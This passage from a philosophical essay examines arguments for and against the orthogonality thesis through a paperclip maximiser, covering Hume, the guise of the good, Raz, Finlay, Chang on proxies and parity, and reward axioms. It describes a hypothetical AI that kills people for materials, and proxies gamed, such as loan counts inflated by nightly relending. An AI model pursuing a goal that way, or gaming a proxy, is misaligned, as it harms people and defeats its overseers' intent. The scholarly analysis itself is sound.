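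Arbital describes this agent in two ways. In the first, "makes more paperclips" plays the role in the agent's reasoning that "is better" plays in a human's. In the second, which Arbital considers deeper, the agent makes no value judgements and deals only in facts about paperclips. When it takes a person apart for materials, it isn't disagreeing with anyone about the worth of human life, because it never considers the matter. Arbital concedes that an efficient agent has to decide which experiments to run and which questions to spend time on, and that this seems to require ranking the options, but it answers that the agent can rank them by expected paperclips. If so, an agent may well need a standard in order to plan, but it could use any standard.

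One objection is that the person in the story wants many things besides money, and that these other wants may be part of what makes the person a good planner. *Instrumental goals are a different and friendlier kind of thing than terminal goals* (2025) supports this with the example of someone who goes out for cocoa powder while baking a cake. They don't melt the oven or break the eggs, because they will need both for the cake. Getting cocoa is only a means, so it comes with many unstated restrictions that a final goal lacks. If human planning relies on such restrictions, its success may not carry over to an agent that wants only paperclips.

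The best reply is in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*. The article answers a different objection, that agents that want resources for their own sake would always be better at getting them, but its reasoning applies here too. A paperclip maximiser also has to look after its means, so it would protect an oven if it needed one. It has to gather metal in a way that leaves it able to make paperclips, and build machines without using up the metal. Any competent agent has to fit thousands of small tasks together like this, whatever it ultimately wants. Most of the work is in the tasks themselves, and laying rails for a cart of titanium is much the same job whether the agent wants to hoard the titanium or make paperclips from it.

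This explains the oven and the eggs, but not why the hired planner refrains from killing the neighbours for their scrap metal. That restraint doesn't come from the wish to be paid. An agent without the restraint would be more dangerous, but not obviously a worse planner. To save the objection, a critic needs a human value that improves planning in a way that calculating how to make more paperclips couldn't. Curiosity might qualify, since people often make useful discoveries while investigating something for its own sake. Arbital replies that a critic who can see that research leads to more paperclips should expect a highly intelligent maximiser to see it too. An agent with less time to think could still benefit from some built-in curiosity. Curiosity would then be a second value the agent needed, but it isn't a moral value, and a paperclip maximiser could have plenty of it.

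### If Hume was wrong about motivation

Someone could accept all this about planning and still expect a superintelligence to become good, on the grounds that it would discover what is morally right, be motivated by that belief, and act on the new motive over its old goal. The second step fails if Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate anybody. But his theory is disputed. Many philosophers accept some form of motivational internalism, the view that whoever sincerely judges an act morally required is thereby motivated to do it. If that view is true and such judgements are beliefs, Hume was wrong. Bostrom therefore gives reasons why the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume's theory is false.

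One reply is that the agent might have other, stronger desires. A paperclip maximiser could be moved a little by the thought that killing is wrong and still want paperclips far more, so in practice it could still kill people to make them. Strictly speaking, it would then have two final goals, so this reply no longer defends the possibility of an agent whose *only* goal is paperclips.

Bostrom's second reason is that an agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the relevant motivating beliefs. Even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, that understanding might require a faculty that prediction and planning do not. This can seem odd, because a superintelligence would presumably outperform people in moral philosophy too. Arbital's answer is that a paperclip maximiser could predict very accurately what people would say and think about right and wrong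 without ever using this knowledge to choose its own ends. A critic may say that it doesn't truly understand morality, but if the missing understanding never causes a false prediction or a failed plan, the agent is just as powerful without it.

Bostrom's remaining suggestion is that a superintelligence might be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs or desires. He adds that the thesis would still hold if someone could build such a system to pursue any given final goal. That condition is very nearly the thesis itself, so the suggestion adds little to the other two.

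These replies answer one objection to the possibility claim. They are not evidence that anybody could build such agents, and Bostrom doesn't say they are.

### From imagining an agent to showing that it is possible

Bostrom also writes that one can "easily conceive" of an AI whose sole fundamental goal is to count grains of sand or make paperclips. But people can imagine things that turn out to be impossible. For example, they can easily picture AIXI running on a large enough computer, although no computer could run it. A critic can argue that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser, too, may seem possible only because nobody has imagined it in enough detail to notice the problem.

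The vast number of possible minds gives the thesis little support. Arbital notes that if a million bits are enough to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible designs, so a claim that at least one mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. It then considers a sceptic who uses the same reasoning to argue that some possible minds think 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds may exist, but they would probably be weak or defective, and the argument doesn't rule out that the same is true of minds that want paperclips. Arbital accepts that for anyone who already doubts the thesis, the number of possible minds supports only a very weak version of it.

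A machine that thought 2 + 2 = 5 would make mistakes whenever it had to add, such as when designing a bridge. To show that wanting paperclips is a similar error, critics would have to find a comparable mistake that it forces an agent to make. Arbital also observes that researchers can write down agent designs that leave the utility function blank, while no obvious design works well and leaves the answer to 2 + 2 blank.

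Defenders therefore rely more on these designs than on imagination. According to Arbital, by early 2017 researchers had specified agents that could reason about themselves and build successors with the same goal, again with a free choice of utility function. The computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements the agent had to consider. If that means 2^(2^n) steps for a statement of size n, a statement of size 10 would take about 10^308 steps, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Nobody could use such an agent, but a critic who accepts that it is possible in principle, and who thinks every practical AI will value all sapient life, has to claim that researchers could make the design efficient for that goal but never for making paperclips.

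Arbital reports no known reason to expect this. The factory example doesn't suggest one either, since choosing the largest number in one column of a table is no harder than choosing it in another. A critic might offer as a reason that a real agent has to fill in the table first, with limited time and memory, and that its values may influence which facts it learns.

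## Whether having a goal already means judging it good

A designer can set a machine's utility function to the number of paperclips, but some philosophers would deny that this gives the machine a goal. In their view, nobody can want something or aim at it without seeing something good in it. This view, called the guise of the good, is roughly the converse of motivational internalism, which holds that anyone who judges an act to be right wants to do it.

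The guise of the good is a claim about psychology. Critics often combine it with the claim that a goal gives an agent a reason to act only if the goal is worth having. The two claims are distinct, because a person can see something good in a worthless goal. Most of the arguments for them concern people, so applying them to machines requires further argument.

### The saucer of mud

The best-known modern argument comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957), which holds that a person who wants something must be able to say what is desirable about it. Anscombe imagined someone who says that he wants a saucer of mud. If he doesn't want it for any purpose, people will try to find out what he likes about it. It would be enough for him to say that the mud stands for something, or that he would like to have one thing that is all his own. But if he insists that nothing about the mud is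 desirable, Anscombe thought, people would no longer know what he meant by "want". He might still go and fetch some mud, and she accepted that trying to get a thing is the most basic sign of wanting it, but she did not think that trying was enough.

This requirement is easy to meet, because the answer can be mistaken and need not be moral. Anscombe discussed Satan's line in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my Good", and thought Satan could explain what he saw in evil, namely that choosing it kept his will free from submission. So the guise of the good doesn't imply that people pursue only good things. Instrumentalists hold that reason can criticise people's choice of means but not their final ends, and Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, even lists parts of Anscombe's book among largely instrumentalist writings, though he says some items on his list are borderline.

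### The man who turns on radios

Another philosopher, Warren Quinn, described a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off, but not in order to hear anything. Quinn argued that this disposition doesn't give the man even a weak reason to turn on the next radio he sees.

Quinn argued against a simple theory of desire, on which wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about. If that theory were true and desires gave people reasons, the man who turns on every radio he sees would have some reason to spend an afternoon in an electrical shop turning on the radios. Quinn thought the man lacks a positive evaluation of what he is doing. Someone who turns on a radio in the ordinary way thinks the music is worth hearing, and this makes sense of the action.

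Fehige, who credits Quinn with putting the question forcefully, gives a similar example. Two years before Bostrom published his paperclip story, Fehige asked readers to imagine a person who is caused to act by the mere thought that the action would maximise the number of garden chairs in the world. He asks why that should make the action reasonable.

But Fehige thinks the missing ingredient is a feeling. He defines desiring something as being such that imagining it fully and vividly would please you, or would at least please you more than imagining the opposite. A child's desire for a new bicycle is her revelling in the thought of it. If she felt nothing and set about getting the bicycle anyway, she would be "a zombie" as far as that desire is concerned.

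If Fehige is right, Quinn's example doesn't establish the guise of the good. Suppose the thought of a radio coming on filled the man with delight. He would then seem to have some reason to turn it on, whether or not he judged that to be good. Anscombe's followers can reply that delight is one way of finding something desirable. But that only requires people to like what they want, and people can like almost anything. Fehige accepts this. He thinks that someone who has really set their heart on a saucer of mud should go ahead and get one, if none of their other desires is at stake. In his view, it would be presumptuous to use a theory of rationality to approve of collecting stamps but not coins.

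### Where the reason for the means comes from

Most philosophers take it for granted that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard (1997) argued in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that this requirement "cannot stand alone", because nothing requires people to take the means to any end unless there are also principles that direct them to adopt certain ends. Everyday cases make this idea attractive. A train ticket to Oxford is worth buying only if there is some reason to be in Oxford. If there is none, making Oxford their goal doesn't obviously give the traveller a reason to buy the ticket.

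Korsgaard argues partly from what it takes to be an agent. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay quotes her view that a person who always let difficulty, dread or dullness derail them would never really will an end. They would act on one desire after another, and nothing would distinguish their will from those desires. On her view, willing an end therefore means making a kind of law for oneself that also applies on other occasions. Finlay doubts that old resolutions have this authority. A parent who vowed in childhood never to make their own children eat vegetables isn't irrational to insist on vegetables now. Korsgaard allows that people may change their minds, as long as they don't do so all the time.

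A paperclip maximiser does very well by this test, because nothing distracts it. If Korsgaard is right, though, it lacks a reason to want paperclips in the first place. Nothing in the argument so far implies that this reason would have to be a moral one. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* objects that Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant confuses the norms of instrumental reasoning with those of moral reasoning by giving both the same source in human rational agency.

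### Raz's attack on instrumental rationality

The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz also thinks that reasons for the means come from the value of the end. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) describes Annabel, who has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed the child, so she also has a reason to buy food, even though feeding the child isn't one of her ends. Raz argues that a man who makes it his goal to poison somebody doesn't gain a reason to buy poison, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh.

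In Raz's account, an end gives a person reasons only if it is worth having. Someone who takes up stamp collecting gains a reason to buy a rare stamp because collecting stamps is worthwhile. People pursue worthless ends because they mistakenly think those ends are worthwhile. Having an end, Raz writes, "involves believing that it is worth having", at least other things being equal. The poisoner believes he has a reason to kill, and so believes he has a reason to buy the poison.

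Something still seems wrong with a poisoner who is set on his plan but never gets round to buying any poison, even if everyone is better off as a result. Raz agrees that the man may be irrational, but denies that this is a special kind of irrationality. A teacher might care about teaching well and know that this means commenting on essays, but be too weak-willed to do it. The same weakness could have stopped him from caring about his teaching at all, even though he believed he ought to. Chronic indecision can likewise keep people from taking the means to their ends, or from adopting ends they know they should adopt. Raz concludes that a single capacity to recognise and respond to reasons governs both means and ends, and that a separate instrumental rationality is a myth.

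If people use the same capacity to choose both means and ends, critics of the orthogonality thesis can ask how a machine could choose means without also being able to choose ends.

The philosopher John Broome once proposed a rule that seems to avoid the trouble with the poisoner. It requires him only to take the means *or* give up the end, so he can comply by giving up the murder. Raz objects that the poisoner would still have a reason to buy the poison, because buying it is also a way to comply, and people have a reason to do whatever would satisfy a reason they have. Broome replied that someone with a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon could do so by eating lunch or by killing themselves, yet they have no reason at all to kill themselves. Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, finds this unconvincing, because strong reasons against an action don't show that there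 is no reason for it. Many readers will side with Broome. If they are right, his rule survives Raz's objection and applies to good and bad ends alike.

### Failing by one's own standards

In *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, Sobel (2005) replies that Raz's examples don't support such a dramatic conclusion. The weak-willed teacher who fails to adopt an end and the poisoner who forgets the poison both fail to take their own advice, so one could widen the idea of instrumental rationality to cover every failure of this kind. Sobel calls these failures "executive" and distinguishes them from failures to discover what is valuable, so a person could be free of executive failures and still be wrong about everything that matters.

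Sobel compares this with logic. An argument is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Experts agree more often about whether an argument is valid than about whether its premises are true. Similarly, people who disagree about which ends are worth pursuing can often agree about what would serve a given end. This is a good reply to Raz, whose examples show that weakness and indecision affect the choice of ends as well as means, but not that a person who can't tell good ends from bad ones must also be bad at pursuing them. Sobel's wider skill does involve a person's own evaluations, since they need some advice to follow, but it doesn't matter which evaluations.

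Some accounts of the failure don't mention value. According to Raz's summary, Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, places the fault in the person's beliefs. Suppose someone intends to buy a car, knows that this is possible only if they intend to make an offer, and knows that they don't intend to make one. They believe they can buy the car, but their other beliefs imply that they can't. Sobel points out that even a person who thought nothing had any value could accept this account. Raz answers that the false belief does little harm. People who believe they can do something impossible usually waste effort on it, but this person isn't making any effort. Raz thinks the real trouble is that the person isn't functioning properly as an agent.

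Sobel also raises the problem of people who want things they see no good in. For example, someone thinks it would be crazy to go to a party, decides to go anyway and forgets to bring beer. Forgetting the beer is a mistake even though the person doesn't think the party is worth going to. Raz allows that people can have ends against their better judgement, but Sobel finds it hard to see what such a person could regard as their reason for having the end. The example isn't conclusive, since most people who go to a party against their better judgement expect to enjoy some of it.

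Sobel suggests that Raz could reply that anyone who adopts an end, even against their own advice, treats it *as if* it were valuable. This would preserve the guise of the good, but only in a weaker form. If treating a thing as valuable means planning and making sacrifices for it, a paperclip maximiser treats paperclips as more valuable than anything else in the universe.

### A rule that nobody can break

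Stephen Finlay defends Hume differently, by denying that there is any rational command to take the means to one's ends. To count as such a command, he says, something must be possible for people to disobey and so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it.

Finlay begins with the simple rule that anyone who desires an end ought to take the means to it, then revises it. If a man can give his wife a sapphire ring only by stealing one, he can reasonably drop the idea, so the rule must allow people to give up an end. Someone who values world peace but believes that only slaughtering half the world's population would bring it about can't reasonably be required either to pursue it or to stop valuing it. The rule must therefore apply to what people intend, not to everything they desire. Finlay's final version is roughly that, at any time, people ought either to intend to do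 what they believe is necessary for their end or to stop intending the end.

Finlay thinks this version is perfectly reasonable and that nobody can break it. Suppose someone intends to spot a kitten on a dark floor and believes the only way is to turn on the light. Finlay argues that as long as they believe this, their intention to spot the kitten includes the intention to turn on the light. He thinks smokers who resolve never to smoke again and then light a cigarette have abandoned the resolution, perhaps for a new one that begins after this cigarette, so they haven't broken the rule. Raz describes a harder case, a smoker who has the goal of quitting and believes the only way is to stop at once, but who is still working up the nerve and hasn't yet formed the intention to stop. Finlay would probably say this smoker intends to quit soon, which is compatible with smoking now.

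If Finlay is right, there is no requirement to take the means to one's ends, so Korsgaard's question about what it rests on doesn't arise. Taking the means is just part of intending the end, whether or not the end is good. A machine that intended to make paperclips would automatically intend whatever it believed necessary for making them.

This argument covers only necessary means, however. Finlay admits in a note that it may also be irrational to take a worse means over a better one for no good reason, though he believes he could extend his case. For a paperclip maximiser, choosing a worse means is the more important kind of mistake. If it must choose between two machines that would both make paperclips, neither machine is necessary. An agent that picked the worse one would be choosing badly while still intending to make paperclips. So the maximiser needs a standard for comparing means,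 but it can use the expected number of paperclips without believing that paperclips are worth having.

### Impossible, or only misnamed?

Suppose that the guise of the good is true. A paperclip maximiser then either sees something good in paperclips or doesn't.

If an agent that pursues paperclips judges them good, it has made a value judgement that almost everyone would call wrong, but the guise of the good allows for wrong judgements. Anscombe might object that an agent who says "there would be more paperclips" hasn't said what is desirable about them, and this would be a fair objection to a human. It would still be hard to show that no possible mind could delight in paperclips as people delight in music. If one could, the objection would establish only that such an agent makes value judgements, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

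If the maximiser sees nothing good in paperclips, it resembles the man with the radios. Anscombe would say that it doesn't want them, and Quinn would say that it has no reason to make them. Although Fehige is an instrumentalist, he would agree that a machine without feelings has no desires in the sense that matters. He dismisses purely behavioural theories of desire because they describe the sort of desire found in robots and thermostats.

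The orthogonality thesis mentions final goals, and a critic may insist that a system without values has none. Such a system could still plan and act, and Bostrom's "intelligence" already covers agents that don't respond properly to reasons. A defender can therefore reword the thesis to say that more or less any level of skill at planning could go with a steady tendency to bring about more or less any outcome. This version is just as alarming. Fehige himself distinguishes what it would be wise for someone to do from what they tend to do, and people worried about a machine mainly need to know what it will tend to do.

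The word "goal" also fits the maximiser better than it fits the man with the radios. He reacts to radios he happens to see, and nothing in Quinn's story suggests that he would look for radios, build them or resist a cure. A maximiser compares distant results and changes its methods when they fail, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by having a goal. Raz accepts that some animals have ends in this sense. They consider alternatives, try, fail and try again, although they can't adopt an end for a reason. So he can't consistently say that every creature with an end believes that end is worth having.

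Critics can nevertheless build their best answer on what Raz says about animals. He thinks the extra mental capacities that humans have transform the ones they share with simpler animals. Even hunger works differently in people, who can deliberate about it and decide to fast. A fox can chase a rabbit without judging anything, but a machine that ran paperclip factories across several continents would have to take up and drop thousands of instrumental goals. It would need abilities that Raz counts as part of good deliberation, such as knowing when to stop deliberating, sticking to a decision and re-examining it when circumstances change. If an agent can do all this only by asking what is worth pursuing, it could ask the same about paperclips. The dispute would then be substantive rather than verbal, because the critic would be claiming that no agent could plan that well and still be related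 to its final goal as Quinn's man is to his radios.

That claim, if true, would count against the possibility of such an agent, but Raz doesn't argue for it. He writes about human beings, who have both abilities, and doesn't rule out other kinds of agent that have only one. The planner with the factory can drop plan C because it yields only 5 paperclips, without any view on whether paperclips are worth making. It would need a further standard to ask that question, and the critic has to explain why skill at planning would supply one.

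Being able to ask the question does not guarantee a good answer either. Annabel can presumably reason about ends as well as most people, yet she may be planning her career brilliantly while the child goes hungry.

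## Whether a vague goal can be made precise without evaluation

Even if an agent can have a goal without judging it good, the goal may be too vague to act on. Suppose a town council tells an artificial agent to give the town a good library. The agent can't begin by comparing building sites, because the instruction leaves open whether the town needs a large collection, a quiet place to study or a room where small children can hear stories. Somebody has to make the goal more specific before anyone can look for means to achieve it, and critics argue that doing so requires value judgements.

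Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, describes Aramis, a transport system in which French government bodies and their main contractor, Matra Transport, invested about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and travel there without changes or stops. Commuters may well want somebody to build this, but the description was too thin for a supplier to bid on a single part. Someone first had to finish deciding what to build, a kind of thinking that philosophers call specification.

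### Deliberation about ends

According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Aurel Kolnai held in 1962 that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. This is nearly the opposite of the natural assumption that people reason about means and simply find themselves with ends. On Kolnai's view, when people work out which means would succeed, they are reasoning about facts, as a scientist does. For example, a forecast that the library roof will take six months is the same whether or not anyone wants a library.

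Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can agree with part of this, since the factory planner's predictions didn't depend on its goal either. But the planner started with a definite goal, such as maximizing the number of paperclips, so if Kolnai was right, it never had to do the truly practical part of the reasoning.

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle allows for reasoning about ends, although Aristotle is often read as saying that people deliberate only about what is "toward the end". Wiggins points out that this phrase covers both means to an end and constituents of it. A means, such as a cloak for keeping warm or a drug for relieving pain, brings about an end that is settled beforehand. Having a constituent of an end already counts as achieving that end, at least in part. Hiring a builder only helps to bring the library about, but a children's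 room might be part of what makes it a good library. The agent can find out from past jobs whether a builder is reliable, but it can't find out in the same way whether a good library has a children's room.

In Wiggins's reading, Aristotle treated specifying the end as an intellectual problem that calls for practical wisdom. But Wiggins also takes Aristotle to think that a self-indulgent man's choices reveal his misconceptions of the end. Such a man has a bad specification that is still definite enough for him to act on, which suggests that an agent can specify an end without being wise and good.

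The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* adds that a vague end can't determine a ranking of outcomes, just as it can't pick out means. Many people want to have a successful career and be loyal friends, but have only a hazy idea of what either involves. They can't yet use the formula for expected utility, because it needs a number for every outcome and they don't know which outcomes would count as success.

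### How to specify an end without being arbitrary

In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) distinguishes specifying an end from finding means to it and from deducing what to do from a rule. Deduction would need rules that apply strictly to every possible act, and the ends people start with are seldom like that. Suppose the council starts with the idea that the library should be open to everyone. Nobody would take this to forbid locking the doors at night, and nobody could deduce the opening hours from it. The council might instead specify the goal by replacing it with a fuller one, such as opening to all residents six days a week, with one late evening for people who work.

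The council could have chosen differently. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson asks how someone can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily, and notes that the person's other ends, some of which may conflict, bear on how best to specify it. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Reasoning*, describes how this can work without a supreme principle that settles every conflict. People can "prune and adjust" their general aims and their particular judgements until these support one another better. If the council can't afford both a late evening and Sunday opening, it might realise that it wanted both for the sake of people with jobs, and keep whichever serves them better.

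This makes specification less arbitrary, but it doesn't make the result good. A second council that wanted to keep poor families out of the town centre could specify "a good library" as a reading room with a high annual fee, which would fit very well with its other aims. Richardson leaves the person deliberating free to revise even the standard of coherence, so a decent councillor could object to the fee, but a callous one could still keep it. The second council has made value judgements just as the first did, though not good ones.

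Some people doubt that any of this is reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on practical reason acknowledges that clarifying an end has no straightforward criteria for success, and that it is often unclear when the job is finished. This encourages the Humean view that nobody reasons about final ends. The entry replies that people have to clarify their most important ends somehow, and that the notion of reason could be widened to include this. The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend much on who is right. Greater intelligence won't improve people's choice of final ends if they don't reason about them, and if they do, a critic still has to show that good reasoning would lead the two councils to the same library.

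### Dewey on ends that change with their means

Richardson's council learns about its end by comparing it with its other ends. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people also learn about their ends by trying to achieve them. He rejected a sharp division between things valued for themselves and things valued as means. He thought that means and ends differ only in when they occur. In *Means and Ends* (1964), a reprinted reply to the Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky, he accepted that only the end, meaning the consequences, can justify the means.

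The entry on moral reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dewey's practical intelligence as a flexible search for what works, in which people remain willing to rethink their ultimate aims. This differs from ordinary trial and error because they may also change their minds about what "working" means. Suppose the council wants a domed reading room, then learns that the dome would use up ten years' book budget. It might conclude that a domed library was never as good an end as it had seemed. Or suppose it opens a temporary library for a year and finds that many pensioners come mainly for company. It might decide that company is part of what a good library provides, although nobody had thought of it before.

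The philosopher Lowell Nissen objected that Dewey confused a goal with the plan for achieving it. If the council wanted people to have plenty to read, giving up the dome may have changed only its plan. Nissen also pointed out that some means never become part of the end, such as the scaffolding used to build a library, and that people don't always value the means as much as the end. He thought Dewey came close to the utopian belief that means must resemble their ends.

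Nissen's distinction between goals and plans seems right, though it can be hard to apply to people, who often have no settled goal behind the plan. It is easy to apply to a paperclip maximiser. When steel becomes expensive, the maximiser may switch to aluminium, but it is still trying to make as many paperclips as possible. The price of steel matters to it only because a higher price means fewer paperclips. The council, by contrast, reconsidered the dome because it also cared about books. Dewey's kind of revision therefore needs an agent that cares about several things or whose goal is still vague, and an agent with one definite final goal does not meet either condition.

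### Chang's case against proxies

A designer could try to avoid the vagueness by replacing "a good library" with something countable, such as the number of loans a year. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang regards such replacements as a fundamental mistake in AI design. In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) compares them to the choice of King Midas, who wanted happiness, good health and his daughter's love, but asked for gold. Gold is a non-evaluative proxy, which means it stands in for a value but can be described without making a value judgement.

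Chang's examples include a recruitment system that Amazon built to find the best applicants. It looked for people who resembled Amazon's successful past hires. Most of these were men, so the system marked down applications that mentioned, for instance, being captain of a women's chess club. An American healthcare system was supposed to identify the patients with the greatest health needs by predicting what their care would cost. Black patients tended to receive less care unless they were much sicker, so their predicted costs understated their needs. By Chang's account, the system missed more than half of the Black patients it should have identified.

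The number of loans would also be a poor proxy. A story hour for toddlers produces no loans, and an agent that cared only about the number could raise it by having everyone's books returned and lent out again each night.

The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's conclusion that such proxies "will necessarily fail" across a wide range of circumstances, even if they give impressive results for a while. The examples show only that certain crude proxies failed, which is not enough to establish that conclusion. Chang's general reason is that what makes something good varies with the circumstances, so no fixed proxy can measure it in all of them. An engineer might reply that a proxy can also depend on circumstances, and that a system trained on enough cases could learn when story hours matter more than loans. Chang would doubt that anyone can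 anticipate all the relevant cases.

Chang proposes giving machines information about values instead. A hiring system would start from reliable people's judgements that a candidate is productive, not from the name of the candidate's school. Chang also recommends building separate small systems, each for a range of situations in which the same values matter. One possible objection is that the machine would still be using a proxy, a record that somebody made a judgement. Chang replies that it would process the content of the judgement, not the fact that somebody made it. Even if Chang is right, a machine could process this content very well and use it for any goal, since an agent that wanted to ruin the town's library would also benefit from knowing what makes it good.

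### Two libraries that cannot be ranked

Once the council has decided what matters in a library, it still has to weigh those things against one another. Suppose plan A offers a large collection in the old town hall, while plan B has half as many books but adds a children's room. Suppose also that the councillors know everything relevant and judge that neither plan is better. Chang argues that the plans still need not be equally good.

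Let A+ be plan A with a hundred extra books. The argument then runs:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.

A and B are therefore not equally good. If they were, the extra books would make A+ better than B. Yet the councillors may reasonably find the choice between A+ and B as hard as the one between A and B.

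Chang uses a choice between a cup of jasmine tea and a cup of rooibos to answer the objection that the councillors just don't know which plan is better. People are the authority on which tea tastes better to them at the moment, so they aren't missing any information. They can still find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly tastier version of one still doesn't taste better than the other.

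Another explanation is that "better" is vague, as "bus" is when someone has to classify an odd-looking vehicle. Chang answers that people can settle whether the vehicle is a bus by stipulating any reasonable, more precise meaning. But nobody should choose a child's foster home by tossing a coin between two precise meanings of "the child's best interests". This example is less conclusive than the tea example, since people may object to the coin only because so much is at stake.

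Many philosophers would say that A and B are incomparable. Chang disagrees, arguing that people often choose rationally between such options, and calls them "on a par". Options on a par are very different, each is better in some respect, and they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Parity is a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Cherwell, Chang accepts that three relations might be enough for quantities such as length and weight, but not for values.

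A machine could represent such cases with a range of weights instead of one exact weight, a possibility Chang considers. Suppose each plan gets a mark out of ten for its books and another for its services to children, and the council thinks books should count for 40% to 60% of the total.

| Plan | Books | Children | Total if books count for 40% | Total if books count for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
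| A | 8 | 4 | 5.60 | 6.40 |
| A+ | 8.2 | 4 | 5.68 | 6.52 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.40 | 5.60 |

If one plan counts as better than another only when it wins at every weight in the range, A+ is better than A, but neither is better or worse than B. The machine would therefore report a hard choice. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project to build systems that would flag such choices for people to consider, for example in recruitment.

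Chang thinks people can respond to a hard choice by committing themselves to one side. If the council committed itself to books, the machine would raise their weight just enough for plan A to win, so books would count for at least slightly more than 50%. The council would have to mean it. Chang holds that committing to an option gives it value it didn't have before, so even a perfect prediction of the council's commitment could not replace the commitment itself.

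### The completeness axiom

The council's judgements violate completeness, a basic assumption of decision theory that requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. No utility function can represent the council's view of the three plans, because giving A and B the same number would rank A+ above B, and giving them different numbers would rank one of them above the other.

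Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the completeness axiom because it restricts the goals that people can give to machines. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can, and many researchers in the field assume that every goal can be expressed in this way. Abel and colleagues draw on a 2023 proof by Bowling and others that a reward function can capture a set of preferences only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, the first of which is completeness. The designer therefore has to rank a walk on the beach against eating breakfast, or happiness against justice, even if there is no common measure for them. Abel and colleagues want designers to know what they are assuming and to look for other ways to describe goals, though they don't propose giving up reward.

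If Abel and colleagues are right, an agent that only maximises reward cannot be given certain goals like the council's. "As many paperclips as possible" is different because it ranks every pair of outcomes: either one has more paperclips or both have the same number.

### Whether an agent needs a view of its own

Defenders can reply that an artificial agent need not share the council's difficulty. Any function that gives each outcome a number satisfies completeness. If the designer fixes the weight of books at 55%, plan A scores 6.2 and plan B scores 5.8, so the agent chooses A and doesn't face a hard choice. Chang would say that the agent treats a hard case as an easy one and so misrepresents what people value. That is a serious fault in a machine that works for the town, but it doesn't make the machine worse at planning. The designer could also have taken the 55% from a random number generator,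 so the weight doesn't have to come from anyone's judgement about books and children.

An agent with only the council's words to go on could try to predict which library the councillors would be happy with. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn by asking questions and interacting with them. Chang objects that such a machine will at some point treat its learning as complete, perhaps wrongly, and that nobody knows how to convey all the unstated restrictions in an ordinary request. If the councillors haven't yet committed themselves, there may also be no settled preference for the machine to discover. These problems could lead to the wrong library, but predicting what other people will approve of is a descriptive task, and the agent can do it without approving of anything itself.

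A designer could also leave the agent's preferences incomplete and let it pick arbitrarily among the options that nothing beats. The agent might then exchange A+ for B, because B is no worse, and exchange B for A, because A is no worse than B. It would end up with A, which is worse than the A+ it started with. It can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. To do so, it has to remember its past options, but it doesn't have to judge whether books matter more than children.

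Chang thinks it is never right to settle a hard case about foster care or a prison sentence by tossing a coin, unless there is an outside reason such as being in a hurry. Most people would probably agree, but tossing a coin is presumably wrong because of something we owe the child or the prisoner. An agent that cared about neither could toss the coin and still carry out the result with great skill.

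### Goals that are hard to give

Even "the number of paperclips" must be made more precise. A designer would have to decide whether plastic ones count, whether a clip must be large enough to hold two sheets of paper, and whether one the machine melts down a second later still counts. These questions resemble the one about the bus, since any definite answer gives the agent something to maximise. Different answers might lead to very different factories, but someone who only wants an example of a pointless goal has no reason to prefer one answer to another. With the library, by contrast, most definite answers are wrong by the town's own standards.

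The maximiser will also need vaguer things, such as a good factory or a reliable supplier, but it wants these only as means. For its purposes, a good factory is simply whichever one leads to more paperclips. The council has no similar standard to refer to when it asks what makes a library good.

Chang's own account fits this reply. She thinks the problem of aligning a machine's results with human values doesn't arise for machines whose aims involve no values, such as one that works out which of two business plans will earn more. She adds that most AI isn't like this, because people also want it to be safe and fair. A machine that only maximised paperclips would have no such further aims, so it would have no evaluative end that a proxy could fail to capture.

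The argument from vagueness therefore shows more about which goals are easy to give a machine than about which goals are possible. It gives little reason to worry less about powerful machines, because the goals that are hard to give are mostly the ones people would want a machine to have.

The argument may still reveal one exception to the orthogonality thesis. Suppose that working out what makes a library good requires the ability to make good value judgements, and that an agent could be superb at prediction and planning without that ability. Such an agent couldn't pursue a good library as its final goal, although it could pursue the library that the council would be most likely to approve. At least one combination of intelligence and goal would then be impossible, but the goal in that combination is a good one.

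## Whether choosing a path takes values the goal does not supply

A clearly defined goal can still leave an agent with choices about how to pursue it. Even if the definition of a paperclip is settled, an agent that wants as many as possible must choose among paths that differ in the resources they require, their risks and their side effects. Critics argue that the agent can't make this choice without values that the goal doesn't supply.

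### A workshop worth ten paperclips

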